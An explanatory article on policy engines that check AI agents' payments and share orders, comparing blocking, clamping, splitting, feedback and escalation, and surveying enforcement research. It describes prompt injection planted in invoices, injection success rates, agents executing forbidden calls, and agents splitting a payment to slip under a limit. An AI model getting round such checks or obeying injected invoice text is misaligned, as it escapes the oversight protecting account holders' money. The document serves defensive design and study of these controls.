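# How policy engines block or correct AI agents' financial actions

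## What a policy engine does with an AI agent's payment or trade

A policy engine is software that checks an AI agent's proposed actions against written rules before they take effect. In finance, those actions are payments, refunds, share orders and portfolio changes, and the rules are mostly limits, such as a maximum sum per payment or a cap on how much of one share an account may hold. The engine allows actions that follow the rules. If an action breaks a rule, the engine can refuse it, change it to comply, or return it to the agent or a person for another decision. Companies that let agents handle real accounts are now choosing among these responses, which have quite different consequences for the people whose money is at stake.

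### Agents, tool calls and the check in between

An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are pieces of software that a developer makes available to it. One tool might look up a balance, and another might send a payment. The model cannot run the tools itself. Anthropic's guide for developers, *How tool use works*, describes the exchange. The developer gives the model a description of each tool and its inputs. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request, the tool call, containing the tool's name and a set of arguments. For a payment, the arguments might be an amount, a payee and an invoice number. The developer's code reads the request, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which then continues. Until the code runs, the call is only a proposed action and no money has moved.

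The policy engine checks an agent's request before it is executed. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example of a rule written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for such rules. A company wants only a user called John to process refunds, and only refunds of 500 dollars or less. The Cedar rule permits a refund when the username is John and the amount in the tool call is below 500. A refund of exactly 500 dollars meets the company's requirement but fails the rule, so the engine would block it. Refusing a legitimate action in this way is called a false block.

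The more freedom an agent has, the more people rely on the policy engine to control its transactions. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of freedom in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent-run commerce. At the first level, the agent only recommends actions and people carry them out. At the second, it executes pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people approve exceptions. At the third, it handles a broad range of transactions within policy constraints, and people review its work periodically. At the fourth, people set goals and constraints but approve no individual transactions. From the second level up, written limits do some of the checking that a person reviewing each payment used to do.

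### Why the limit cannot live in the prompt

A simpler option is to put the limit in the prompt, the instructions the model receives, with a line such as "never pay more than 10,000 euros without asking". Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an instruction only lowers the odds of a violation, because no mechanism stops the payment if the model proposes it anyway. This can happen because a language model produces its output from probabilities, so the same agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task.

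Attackers can make this worse through prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in material the agent reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. An invoice can carry such instructions because a stranger can write it and the agent has to read it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* attributes the weakness to language models' inability to reliably separate commands from data, and concludes that developers should treat the model as untrusted.

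Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how often plain-language policies fail. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent for a shop, an airline or a telephone company receives the company's policy as text. They turned part of each policy into formal rules and ran five Qwen models with and without a program that checked every call against those rules. Without the check, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, each of which changed a record. With the check, they carried out none. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the count is a poor guide to how often a leading model would break the rules. But the larger models were not reliably safer. On a second benchmark, which tests resistance to prompt injection, indirect attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against the smallest model, 37.0% against a 9-billion-parameter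 model and 28.3% against the largest. Perhaps more capable models are also better at carrying out what an attacker asks.

A check outside the model is ordinary code that returns the same verdict for the same input. When it compares 12,000 with 10,000, no wording in the invoice can change the result. Sankar and colleagues explain that this guarantee holds only if every consequential call passes through the check and the facts the check relies on are true. The first condition fails if the agent can reach the bank account another way, such as through code that it writes and runs itself. Even when both conditions hold, the engine can enforce only what somebody has written as a rule.

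### Where companies use such checks

In September 2026 the US broker Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. Customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time and require it to seek confirmation first. By default, they must approve each trade, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase let customers connect their own agents. In May 2026 Robinhood suggested using agents to rebalance portfolios and look for concentration risk, among other uses, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The article also reports a warning from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, that agents may go beyond what a user intended.

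Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* describes a virtual card for purchases that requires the customer either to approve each one or to set a monthly limit. For business payments, the payments company Rain checks the payee, amount and frequency before its system attempts a transaction, and anything outside the permitted range does not proceed, according to The Paypers' *Rain launches Agent Control Layer for AI payments*. With Sunrate's card for supplier payments and travel spending, the system flags or blocks exceptions and sends riskier transactions to a person, according to The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents*. Refund limits are a standard example of a rule for Amazon's general-purpose engine for agent tool calls. The engine has been on sale since March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Mint's *AI bots are using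 credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that several large US banks have moved to keep outside agents away from deposit accounts.

### An invoice for 12,000 euros

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, under a rule that no single payment may exceed 10,000 euros. A supplier delivers machine parts and sends an invoice for 12,000 euros, which the agent proposes to pay in full. The policy engine detects the violation and can respond in five ways.

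| Response | What the engine does | What leaves the account |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Refuses the payment; neither the agent nor its operator can override the refusal at that moment | Nothing |
| Clamp | Cuts the amount down to the limit and sends it | 10,000 euros |
| Split | Replaces the payment with two smaller ones | 10,000 and 2,000 euros |
| Feedback | Refuses the payment and tells the agent why, so that it can propose again | Depends on the next proposal |
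| Escalation | Holds the payment and passes the decision to a person | 12,000 euros if the person agrees, otherwise nothing |

The clamp and the split are both repairs, which are changes the engine makes to an action so that it passes the rules. A soft block is a milder form of refusal, either a warning or a hold that a person may override.

Judging the five requires knowing what the limit is for. We assume the finance director wanted no single mistake to cost more than 10,000 euros, and wanted someone to look at any larger payment before it goes out.

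A hard block stops the payment whether the invoice is genuine, forged or misread. If the invoice is genuine, the engine has produced a false block even though it applied its rule correctly. The supplier goes unpaid, and the invoice falls overdue unless somebody learns of the refusal. It is also easy to block too much. Kaptein and colleagues describe the extreme case of an engine that blocks every task, which prevents all violations but delivers nothing of value. Sankar and colleagues came close to this in one test, where agents could read records but not change them. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, apparently mainly because so many of those tasks required a change.

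The clamp is a poor compromise for an invoice. The supplier receives 2,000 euros too little and may well treat the bill as unpaid, and someone in accounts has to work out why the payment doesn't match the invoice. Nobody has looked at the payment, so the director's second aim has failed. The clamp also doesn't correct a wrong figure. If the invoice had been for 1,200 euros and the agent had misplaced the decimal point, the engine would still send the supplier 10,000 euros.

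Splitting the payment is best for the supplier, because the full sum arrives on time. Each payment is within the limit, so the original rule, read literally, permits the split. But splitting defeats the purpose of the limit, since 12,000 euros leaves the account without anyone reviewing it, and the same method would work for 120,000. An employee who did this by hand would be expected to explain it. The company could close the gap by adding another rule, such as a daily total per supplier, and Rain's controls on frequency partly address the problem.

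Feedback leaves the agent to fix the problem, and how well that works depends on the reason it is given. It works well in an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a system for keeping tool-calling agents within company policy. A retail agent proposes to refund a returned order to the customer's credit card. The check blocks the call with a message explaining that refunds must go to the original means of payment or to an existing gift card, and identifying the one gift card that qualifies. The agent resubmits the refund with that card, and 989.70 dollars goes to the right place. By contrast, a reason such as "The payment exceeds 10,000 euros" doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. The agent might ask someone in accounts, or it might propose two payments of 6,000 euros to stay under the limit. Kaptein and colleagues warn more generally that restrictions can push agents towards routes that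 nobody anticipated.

Escalation fits the director's aims best. A person opens the invoice, compares it with the delivery and releases the 12,000 euros. This delays the payment and takes up the reviewer's attention. Kaptein and colleagues doubt that people can meaningfully review everything that a fleet of agents sends them, and a reviewer who is short of time and faces a long text may approve the request without checking it. One invoice a week above the limit is manageable, but several hundred a day would need more reviewers or a different limit.

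### A share order above the limit

The same engine can also check trades in a brokerage account. For example, an agent might propose to buy 1,200 shares of a company when the rule caps any single order at 1,000.

Clamping works fairly well in this case. The investor ends up with 1,000 shares, five-sixths of the intended stake, and gains or loses five-sixths as much when the price moves. Nobody is owed the other 200 shares. If the cap is meant to limit the damage from one bad order, clamping achieves that too. But a smaller order is not always adequate. An investor who sells shares to exit a company completely, or buys them to offset a risk elsewhere, still carries part of the risk if the order is cut.

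Splitting an order also differs from splitting a payment. Traders routinely break a large order into pieces because a big order can move the price against the person placing it. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, lists order slicing among the standard functions of a trading agent's execution module. If the broker set the cap to protect the market price, an order for 1,000 shares followed later by one for 200 is what the broker wanted. If the cap was meant to limit how much the account can lose on one company, the second order defeats that purpose, just as the second payment defeated the finance director's.

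Escalation gets harder with trades, because prices move while the person decides. Roberts describes Robinhood agents that can run a strategy overnight, when an order that needs approval would have to wait until the customer woke up. Volume is also a problem. By Robinhood's figures, agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day in late September, and more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them. If the two figures cover the same accounts, that is an average of up to 200 transactions a day per customer, far more than most people would want to review.

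### What the rule leaves open

For both payments and trades, the engine checks whether a number in the tool call exceeds a number in a rule. Reducing the amount to fit the rule leaves a supplier partly unpaid, but it gives an investor most of what they wanted. Nobody could predict this difference from the limits alone. A rule specifies what the agent may not do, and people who write rules usually haven't thought about what should happen instead. They don't need to in Cedar, which can only allow or deny an action, but the question arises once an engine can edit the action.

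Sankar and colleagues designed a procedure for repairing refused calls, which so far they have tried only on recorded refusals and not on live calls. In their example, an account has a budget of 100 units, of which 60 are already spent, and the agent proposes to spend another 70. The procedure can cut this to 40, but only "when the task allows a smaller amount". So the policy must allow the new call, and the change must preserve what the user wanted. The engine can check the first condition against the budget, but someone has to tell it whether 40 units would be any use to the person who asked for 70.

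## How the engine reaches its decision

When the agent proposes to pay the 12,000-euro invoice, the engine must first look up other facts, such as the account balance and how much has already been paid out today. It then compares 12,000 with the 10,000-euro threshold, which is the easy part. Finally, it must combine the results of several rules into one verdict, act on it, and record what it did so that the next decision can take this one into account.

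### Facts the agent cannot write

Sankar and colleagues describe these steps for LeanGuard, the checking program they tested on customer-service agents. LeanGuard treats each tool call as untrusted data. An adapter, ordinary code written for one company's systems, then takes a snapshot of the company's database, checks that the call's arguments are well formed and works out the facts the rules need. For our invoice, the balance would come from the bank's records, the payee's details from the supplier file, and the day's earlier payments from the engine's own log.

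Nothing the model writes can replace these facts. If the agent adds the note "approved by the finance director" to a payment, a rule that requires approval ignores the note and checks for an approval record, which only a separate confirmation screen can create. Text that the agent has read in an invoice or an email doesn't count as evidence either. If the engine accepted either kind of text, an attacker could use prompt injection to supply both the request and the evidence that it was legitimate.

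The engine can use trusted records to confirm that the company has 12,000 euros, but not that it owes that amount, which appears only in the invoice. To check the debt, it would need a purchase order or delivery record that the agent could not have altered. The adapter can also be wrong. In the customer-service tests, LeanGuard stopped 72 calls because its adapter had trouble with the precision of prices. A separate call to a language model replaced the confirmation screen, and an audit by Sankar and colleagues found that the model had recorded some approvals incorrectly, including one in which it left out the user's payment limit.

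### Combining the rules

LeanGuard's rules come in three kinds. A permit marks a class of actions as authorised, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a prohibition rules an action out whatever else is true. The engine combines them in one formula:

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ no evaluation error

The letters p, r and f stand for the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to the call. The engine allows the call if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition holds, and it evaluates all of them without an error. Sankar and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that the running program follows this formula.

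For the invoice, a permit might let the agent pay any supplier on the company's list. That permit applies, but the engine refuses the payment because it fails the requirement that payments be at most 10,000 euros. No permit can override a failed requirement. The engine also refuses any action that no permit covers, so a new tool is blocked until somebody writes a permit for it.

The last part of the formula deals with missing information. LeanGuard distinguishes an error from a false answer and refuses the call whenever it cannot evaluate a relevant part, which engineers call failing closed. Suppose a prohibition covers payees on a sanctions list, and the list fails to load. If a program treated "the payee is on the list" as false, the "not" in front would turn that into true, and the payment would pass this check.

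*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that encountered bad data of this sort in practice. The agent has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which follows live market prices but holds no real money. At one point its price feed returned a previous closing price that was not a finite number. In most programming languages, a comparison with "not a number" is false, so a rule such as "refuse if the price has moved more than 10%" would not have triggered. A check in AllPath's code caught the value.

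An engine that refuses every action it cannot evaluate can block legitimate ones. In a simulated finance application, LeanGuard stopped 835 market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, because they contained no price and it could not determine their effect. The agents had no permission to trade in that test, so the orders would have failed anyway. But market orders are routine in a live account, and an engine that refused them all would be impractical. A trusted price feed would let the engine estimate an order's cost, though the price could still change before the order goes through.

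### More than two verdicts

LeanGuard's formula can only allow or deny an action. An engine that can also shrink an order or send it to a person needs a way to choose among these responses.

Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, propose a method for crypto trading called Survivability-Aware Execution, or SAE. It returns ALLOW, LIMIT or BLOCK, where LIMIT is a repair that lets the trade go ahead in a reduced form. The verdict depends on three inputs:

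- The market regime is calm, volatile or extreme, depending on recent price swings and trading conditions.
- The risk score is a number between 0 and 1. A statistical model estimates from recent trades, losses and the account's margin how likely it is that risk on the account is escalating.
- The trust state describes the agent's software. It covers where its add-ons came from, how much damage its tools could do, and whether a monitor has raised an alert for prompt injection.

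The default risk score thresholds are 0.50 for LIMIT and 0.70 for BLOCK. In one example, an agent requests a position with five times leverage, so most of the money is borrowed. Market conditions are extreme, and the agent's add-on comes from a doubtful source. SAE returns LIMIT, removes the borrowing and imposes a 120-second pause.

SAE checks a list of rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Borjigin and colleagues don't print the list, so it is unclear how the two thresholds interact with the regime and the trust state. The order could change the outcome. If "volatile market: LIMIT" comes before "risk score over 0.70: BLOCK", an account with a score of 0.95 in a volatile market gets a smaller trade, whereas the reverse order would block the trade. Order doesn't matter in LeanGuard, because every requirement and prohibition in its formula must be satisfied.

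De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), at the bank Santander, tested a first-match list on invented banking cases such as credit approvals and fraud alerts. Their paper, *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, prints the list. A language model chooses whether to approve, approve conditionally, escalate, defer or decline. Seven fixed rules, called gates, run before the model, and if one matches, the model never gets the case. An eighth gate runs after the model and can overrule it. The risk score and the completeness of the file both range from 0 to 1, and the flags mark concerns such as money laundering or insider dealing.

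| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk above 0.9 and a sanctions flag | Decline |
| 2 | Risk above 0.85 and at least three flags | Escalate |
| 3 | Amount above 1 million dollars and risk above 0.7 | Escalate |
| 4 | Completeness below 0.15 | Defer |
| 5 | Money-laundering flag and risk above 0.7 | Decline |
| 6 | Insider-dealing flag | Escalate |
| 7 | At least two severe flags and risk above 0.6 | Decline |
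| After the model | Completeness below 0.3 | Defer, or escalate if risk is above 0.7 |

The order of the gates produces some odd results, such as a milder verdict for a larger sum. Gate 5 declines a 900,000-dollar case with a complete file, a money-laundering flag and a risk score of 0.75. If the same case involves 1.1 million dollars, gate 3 matches first and sends it to a person, who may approve it. Perhaps the bank would want a person to look at every large case, but someone reading gate 5 alone would not expect this result.

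With the gates and three other controls outside the model, 90.9% of decisions matched the intended answer, compared with 42.2% when the model had the policy only as text. That comparison makes the gates look better than they are, because De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González generated the intended answers with rules about risk, flags and completeness, which most of the gates also test. When they removed information from the cases, the share of correct decisions fell to 38.8%. They also tested only one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which is now old.

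AllPath uses trading rules instead of a score. Ordinary code checks each rule, such as "if the price falls below 170, sell everything", against market prices. The account's owner decides in advance what should happen when a rule is triggered. At the level "notify", the system only tells the owner. At "confirm", it queues the order for approval, and at "auto", it places the order itself. A rule can also be marked "hard", which leaves the agent no discretion over it.

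Every order must also pass fixed caps, such as those on its value and on the number of trades per day. Zhang exempts an order from the value caps if it closes an option position, because closing a position reduces risk and a refusal could trap the owner in it. The agent may propose changes to the trading rules, but the code rejects any proposal to change the authorisation level, so the agent cannot switch itself from "confirm" to "auto". The evidence on the approval queue is limited. In seven and a half weeks, only 12 stock orders went through it, and the owner approved 11.

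### Earlier actions and actions under way

An engine that looks at one call at a time cannot enforce a limit on a total. Suppose the company sets a daily limit of 10,000 euros per supplier to catch split payments, and the agent proposes two payments of 6,000 euros to the same supplier within a few seconds. If the engine checks only the bank's records, where the first payment has not yet appeared, it allows both, and 12,000 euros leaves the account.

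LeanGuard avoids this by recording a reservation before the tool runs. The first 6,000 euros counts against the limit as soon as the engine allows the payment. After the tool runs, LeanGuard records whether the action succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. An action with an unknown outcome keeps its reservation, and LeanGuard doesn't retry it automatically. The drawback is that a payment that actually failed can use up part of the day's budget until somebody determines its outcome.

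A similar gap can cause double payments. Zhang lists a flaw in AllPath that would have allowed two processes to claim the same order. Both would have read the order's status as approved and unsent, and both would have sent it. The remedy is an atomic claim, an indivisible step that checks the order's status and marks it as taken, so the second process can't claim it. Reviewers found the flaw before the code went live.

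A mistake in the opposite direction did reach the live system. The broker's software returned a success code without an order number, and AllPath recorded the order as submitted. AllPath used up five single-use rules this way, on trades that never existed. No automatic check caught the error, and the owner found it by reading the journal. AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

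Other rules concern the sequence of actions. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine built at Google that checks each tool call against the calls before it. Before the agent starts work, a separate language model writes a policy for that task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay the amount listed.

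Sapien turns this policy into an automaton, which is a set of states joined by permitted steps. In the starting state, the only permitted step is to read the list. After the agent reads it, Sapien stores the result and moves to a state that permits a payment if the payee and the amount pass their checks. If the policy allows only one payment, no step remains after it, and Sapien refuses a second. When the agent's calls so far fit several paths through the policy, Sapien tracks them all and refuses a call only if no path permits it.

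Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent, then tested whether any sequence of calls the policies permit would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of short simulated tasks that includes banking, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on which model wrote the policies. Simple lists of allowed tools ruled out 83% to 87%. On a benchmark of longer tasks, with one model, the policies ruled out 65% and the lists 32%. Tracking the sequence of calls doesn't verify the data, so if somebody has slipped a forged Acme invoice into the invoice list, a payment that matches its amount would presumably pass.

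All of this depends on a good log, which also lets people work out later why a payment went through. SAE records the rule that matched, the limits in force, the final action and a snapshot of the inputs. LeanGuard's logs were complete enough for Sankar and colleagues to replay 7,720 decisions from their tests and get the same verdict every time.

### Before and after the signature

The engine can change a payment from 12,000 to 10,000 before passing it on, but this only works if the payment hasn't yet been digitally signed. Crypto payments and many of the instructions that companies send to their banks carry a digital signature, which the sender's software computes from the exact content of the instruction and a secret key. The recipient checks that the signature matches the content and rejects the instruction if even one digit has changed since signing.

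Once a payment is signed, an engine can forward, hold or drop it, but cannot edit it. Correcting the amount requires a new payment, signed by the key holder. An engine that corrects payments therefore has to sit between the agent and the key. The agent must also have no access to the key, since it could otherwise sign the original payment and send it directly. The check should be the last step before signing, because if another program changes the arguments in between, the engine's decision no longer applies to the payment being signed. SAE has roughly this position for trades, between the trading strategy and the software that submits orders to the exchange.

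A person's approval can keep the details fixed in much the same way. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments, the details on the user's screen and the state of the database at that moment. Each confirmation works only once. If the engine cut the payment to 10,000 euros after the finance director had approved 12,000, the approval would no longer count.

A proposal can also become outdated while it waits for approval. In AllPath, six of the agent's proposed changes to trading rules waited a median of 8.8 hours for the owner's decision, and one waited more than three days. AllPath therefore repeats its checks on a rule change when the owner approves it. For an order, it shows the owner the current price alongside the price when the rule fired.

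### From an English rule to code

Company policies are usually in plain language, and somebody has to turn them into rules that a program can evaluate. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a design called the Lean-Agent Protocol, in which an AI system does this. A compliance officer writes a sentence such as "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic AI, translates it into Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard's rules are also written in Lean 4. If the code contains logical inconsistencies, Aristotle revises it until it compiles, and the system stores the result.

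Later a trading agent proposes, say, a market order for 50,000 Apple shares. The protocol's software adds current facts such as the available capital and turns the proposal into a mathematical claim that the trade satisfies every stored rule. Lean's proof checker then tries to verify the claim. If it succeeds, the order goes through. If it fails for any reason, the system blocks the order and saves the error for the audit log.

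The compiler can confirm that the code is consistent, but not that it means what the compliance officer meant. The sentence about 10% has at least three readings. Take a firm that starts the day with 1 million dollars:

- If each trade may use 10% of the morning's capital, the agent can make ten trades of 100,000 dollars and spend everything.
- If each trade may use 10% of what is left, the limits are 100,000 dollars, then 90,000, then 81,000, and so on.
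- If all the day's trades together may use 10%, the agent has to stop after the first 100,000 dollars.

All three would compile, and the engine will always apply whichever one the system stores. If that rule is too loose, the log will show only passed checks. An overly strict rule is easier to notice because it produces false blocks, which somebody is likely to complain about. Rashie accepts that the result is correct only relative to the formal statement, and identifies translation as the design's main vulnerability. An attacker who could influence Aristotle might obtain valid code that permits what the policy forbids.

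The paper's section on translation error rates gives no error rate. Rashie supports the claim that checks take microseconds with figures from Amazon's Cedar, where checking an access request against a Lean model took 5 microseconds on average. Those timings come from a different system and a simpler kind of rule, and they don't measure whether a translation is faithful.

Other projects show some of what can go wrong. For LeanGuard, an AI tool drafted the 45 rules for the customer-service tests, and people then reviewed and corrected them all by hand. Two of the rules were still stricter than the policies they came from, and those two accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped. Nobody reviews Sapien's policies, and agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with them than without them. In one case, the policy had "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had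 "London Luxury". In another, a check blocked an update to a standing order for rent because the system had stored the order as a one-time payment.

AllPath had a rule that erred in the other direction. One of its strategy files was supposed to keep the chipmaker Nvidia below 12% of the account, but the limit was written as "less than 12", while elsewhere the file used fractions, such as 0.2 for 20%. A holding bought with the account's own money cannot exceed 1 on that scale, so the cap could never have stopped a purchase. The agent found the mistake in a nightly review of its own rules, and the owner approved the correction.

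## What blocking and editing can guarantee

Even a correctly coded policy engine may be unable to enforce certain rules. Which rules it can enforce depends on whether it can only refuse actions or can also change them. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory in the early 2000s for monitors that watch ordinary programs. It also applies to policy engines, because they do the same job for agents.

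### Rules that a refusal can enforce

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that monitors that can only stop a program when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. Every sequence of actions that breaks such a rule does so at a definite step, and no later action can undo the violation. The limit of 10,000 euros per payment is a safety property because once a payment of 12,000 euros has left the account, no further payment can make the sequence comply. To enforce the limit, the monitor only has to refuse that payment.

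Blocking alone can't enforce a rule that requires something to happen. In one of Schneider's examples, once a customer pays for a service, the seller may do nothing except provide it. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else, but the seller can still do nothing at all. Similarly, an engine that only refuses payments can keep an agent from paying the wrong supplier, but it can't ensure that the agent pays the right one.

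Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by refusing actions. For example, a company may have a rule that it must pay every invoice within 30 days. Missing the deadline is a definite breach that no later payment can repair, but the engine cannot prevent it by refusing an action, because the breach happens when time passes without a payment. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds a user may wait for a resource.

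Market prices cause the same problem as clocks. Suppose an account holds 100,000 euros of its owner's money, and a rule caps leverage, the value of the holdings divided by the owner's own money, at 2. The agent borrows another 100,000 euros and buys shares for 200,000, which puts leverage exactly at the cap. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth 180,000 euros, the debt is still 100,000 and the owner has 80,000 left. Leverage is now 2.25, although the agent has done nothing since the purchase. Refusing orders cannot bring it back to 2; somebody has to sell 20,000 euros' worth of shares and repay that much of the debt. An engine that can only refuse orders can therefore only enforce a weaker rule, such as one against orders that would take leverage above 2 at current prices.

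Rules about the use of information fail for another reason. Checking them requires knowing what the agent would have done if it had known something else, and the monitor has access only to what the agent did. Suppose an agent must not trade on confidential news of a merger. If it reads the merger file and then buys shares in one of the companies, the engine has no way to determine whether it would have bought them anyway. The engine can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as no trades in either company once the agent has opened the file. Schneider describes a monitor of this type, which stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The stricter rule causes false blocks, since some of the refused trades would have had nothing to do with the merger.

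Monitors that only refuse actions are easy to combine. If one enforces a payment limit and the next enforces a list of payees, together they enforce both rules. But engines that edit actions can undo each other's work. For example, if one engine caps share orders at 1,000 and the next rounds them up to full lots of 300, the first cuts an order for 1,200 shares to 1,000 and the second raises it back to 1,200.

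### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, extended the theory to monitors that edit. They distinguish four kinds:

- A truncation automaton can only stop the program, like Schneider's monitors.
- A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can stop the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can do all of these things.

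In these terms, a hard block on one payment is a suppression. A clamp is an edit, because it drops the order for 1,200 shares and inserts one for 1,000.

Ligatti and colleagues hold all four to the same two requirements. Write σ for the sequence of actions that the agent proposes, E(σ) for the sequence that the engine lets through, and P(σ) for the statement that σ satisfies the rules. The requirements are then:

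Soundness: P(E(σ)) for every σ

Transparency: if P(σ), then E(σ) ≅ σ

Soundness means that everything the engine lets through satisfies the rules. Transparency means that the engine preserves any sequence that already complies. The sign ≅ means "has the same effect as", and someone has to decide which differences matter for each system. If an agent cancels the same order twice, an engine can drop the second cancellation, which would have changed nothing, and still be transparent.

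Suppose a policy caps each order at 1,000 shares. If the agent proposes to buy 600 shares and then 300, transparency requires the engine to pass both orders. If the agent proposes 600 and then 1,200, soundness requires the engine to block or change the second order. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, because an engine that refuses everything is sound and one that passes everything is transparent.

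### Holding actions back

Suppose a rule requires every share purchase to come with a stop-loss order, which is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level. The agent buys first and places the stop-loss second. The purchase alone breaks the rule, but the next action can fix the violation, so the rule isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the agent has no good option when the agent tries to buy. If the monitor allows the purchase, the agent may never place the stop-loss, but if it blocks the purchase, it may stop a sequence that would have complied.

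An edit automaton can hold the purchase until the agent proposes the stop-loss, then release both. This method works for any rule that a program can check on a finite sequence of actions, provided that doing nothing complies. The engine releases actions only when the whole sequence proposed so far complies. The released actions therefore always satisfy the rules, and if the agent's complete sequence complies, the engine has released all of it by the end.

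This suits payments that can wait. If a company wants its agent to file an invoice in the accounts for every payment, the engine can hold a transfer at ten in the morning and release it at three, when the agent files the invoice. The supplier is no worse off as long as the money arrives by the due date, so the company can reasonably treat a transfer at three as equivalent to one at ten.

But a share purchase made five hours later is a different purchase. If the price has risen from 100 to 104 euros, 1,000 shares cost an extra 4,000 euros. The engine may also never send the purchase. An agent that wants to set its stop-loss 5% below the price it paid learns that price only from the result of the purchase, so the engine would be waiting for the stop-loss while the agent waited for the price.

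Ligatti and colleagues define a stricter standard, called precise enforcement, for programs that need an answer before they can continue. The engine has to pass each action of a compliant sequence before it considers the next one. They proved that if the program can propose any actions in any order, every kind of monitor, including one that edits actions, can enforce safety properties and no others under this standard. In our example, a purchase followed by a stop-loss complies, so the engine has to let the purchase through at once, and compliance then depends on whether the agent places the stop-loss.

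The engine could place the stop-loss itself, but if the agent then places one too, a fall in the price would trigger both, and the account would try to sell 2,000 shares when it holds 1,000. An engine also can't insert an action it is unable to produce. Ligatti and colleagues give secret keys as an example of something a monitor may lack, and an engine without the account's signing key can't add a crypto payment.

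A simpler solution is to change the tool so that the purchase and the stop-loss form a single order, which some brokers support. The rule then becomes a safety property, and the engine can enforce it by refusing any purchase that has no stop-loss attached.

### What transparency leaves open

Neither requirement covers how an engine should correct a bad order. Suppose the cap is again 1,000 shares per order, and the agent proposes to buy 600 shares of a company, then 1,200, then 300. An engine could respond to the middle order in any of these ways:

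| What the engine does | Orders that reach the broker |
|---|---|
| Stops the agent | Buy 600 |
| Drops the order | Buy 600, buy 300 |
| Cuts the order to the limit | Buy 600, buy 1,000, buy 300 |
| Splits the order | Buy 600, buy 1,000, buy 200, buy 300 |
| Replaces the order with a sale | Buy 600, sell 1,000, buy 300 |

All five engines are sound, assuming no other rule forbids the sale. All five can also be transparent, because transparency applies only to sequences that comply, and this one doesn't. An engine that sells shares when the agent tried to buy them therefore meets the formal standard as well as the clamp does.

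The standard also protects compliant orders less than it seems to. It applies to whole sequences, so a single bad order removes the protection from the orders around it. The engine that stops the agent never places the harmless order for 300 shares. Holding actions back is even worse here, because once the agent has proposed 1,200 shares, the sequence can never comply again, and the engine would hold back every later order permanently. A company would want a stronger guarantee that each compliant order passes unchanged, even if the engine has just refused another.

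*Predictability of Enforcement* (Bielova and Massacci, 2011) calls the missing property predictability. One way to define it precisely is to borrow the idea of continuity from mathematics, so that a slightly bad order leads to a slight correction. This requires measuring the correction distance, which is how far the corrected action lies from the proposed one. For a clamp, the distance is small when the violation is small. For example, reducing a buy order from 1,001 shares to 1,000 changes it by one share, whereas replacing it with a sale of 1,000 changes it by 2,001.

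A hard block does poorly on this measure because it allows an order for 1,000 shares in full but rejects an order for 1,001 entirely. Yet people who know the limit can easily predict what a block will do. A small correction can also be wrong. Cutting payment of the 12,000-euro invoice to 10,000 changes the amount by only a sixth but leaves the supplier 2,000 euros short. The measure of distance has to reflect what people care about, which for an invoice is mostly whether the supplier has been paid in full.

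### Shields for learning agents

Researchers face the same question in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is a monitor that blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions. Designers of shields usually aim for minimal interference, which means that the shield intervenes only when the agent's choice would be unsafe. This limits how often the shield intervenes, but it doesn't by itself limit how much the replacement differs from the agent's choice.

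*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield by Alshiekh and colleagues that partly deals with this. The agent submits several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked one that is safe. A trading agent could submit "buy 1,200 shares, otherwise 1,000, otherwise none". If buying 1,200 were unsafe but buying 1,000 were safe, the correction would be the agent's own second choice. If none of the listed actions is safe, however, the shield picks a safe one at random, which in a brokerage account would mean a random permitted trade.

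Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 works and sorted them by how they keep the agent to safe actions:

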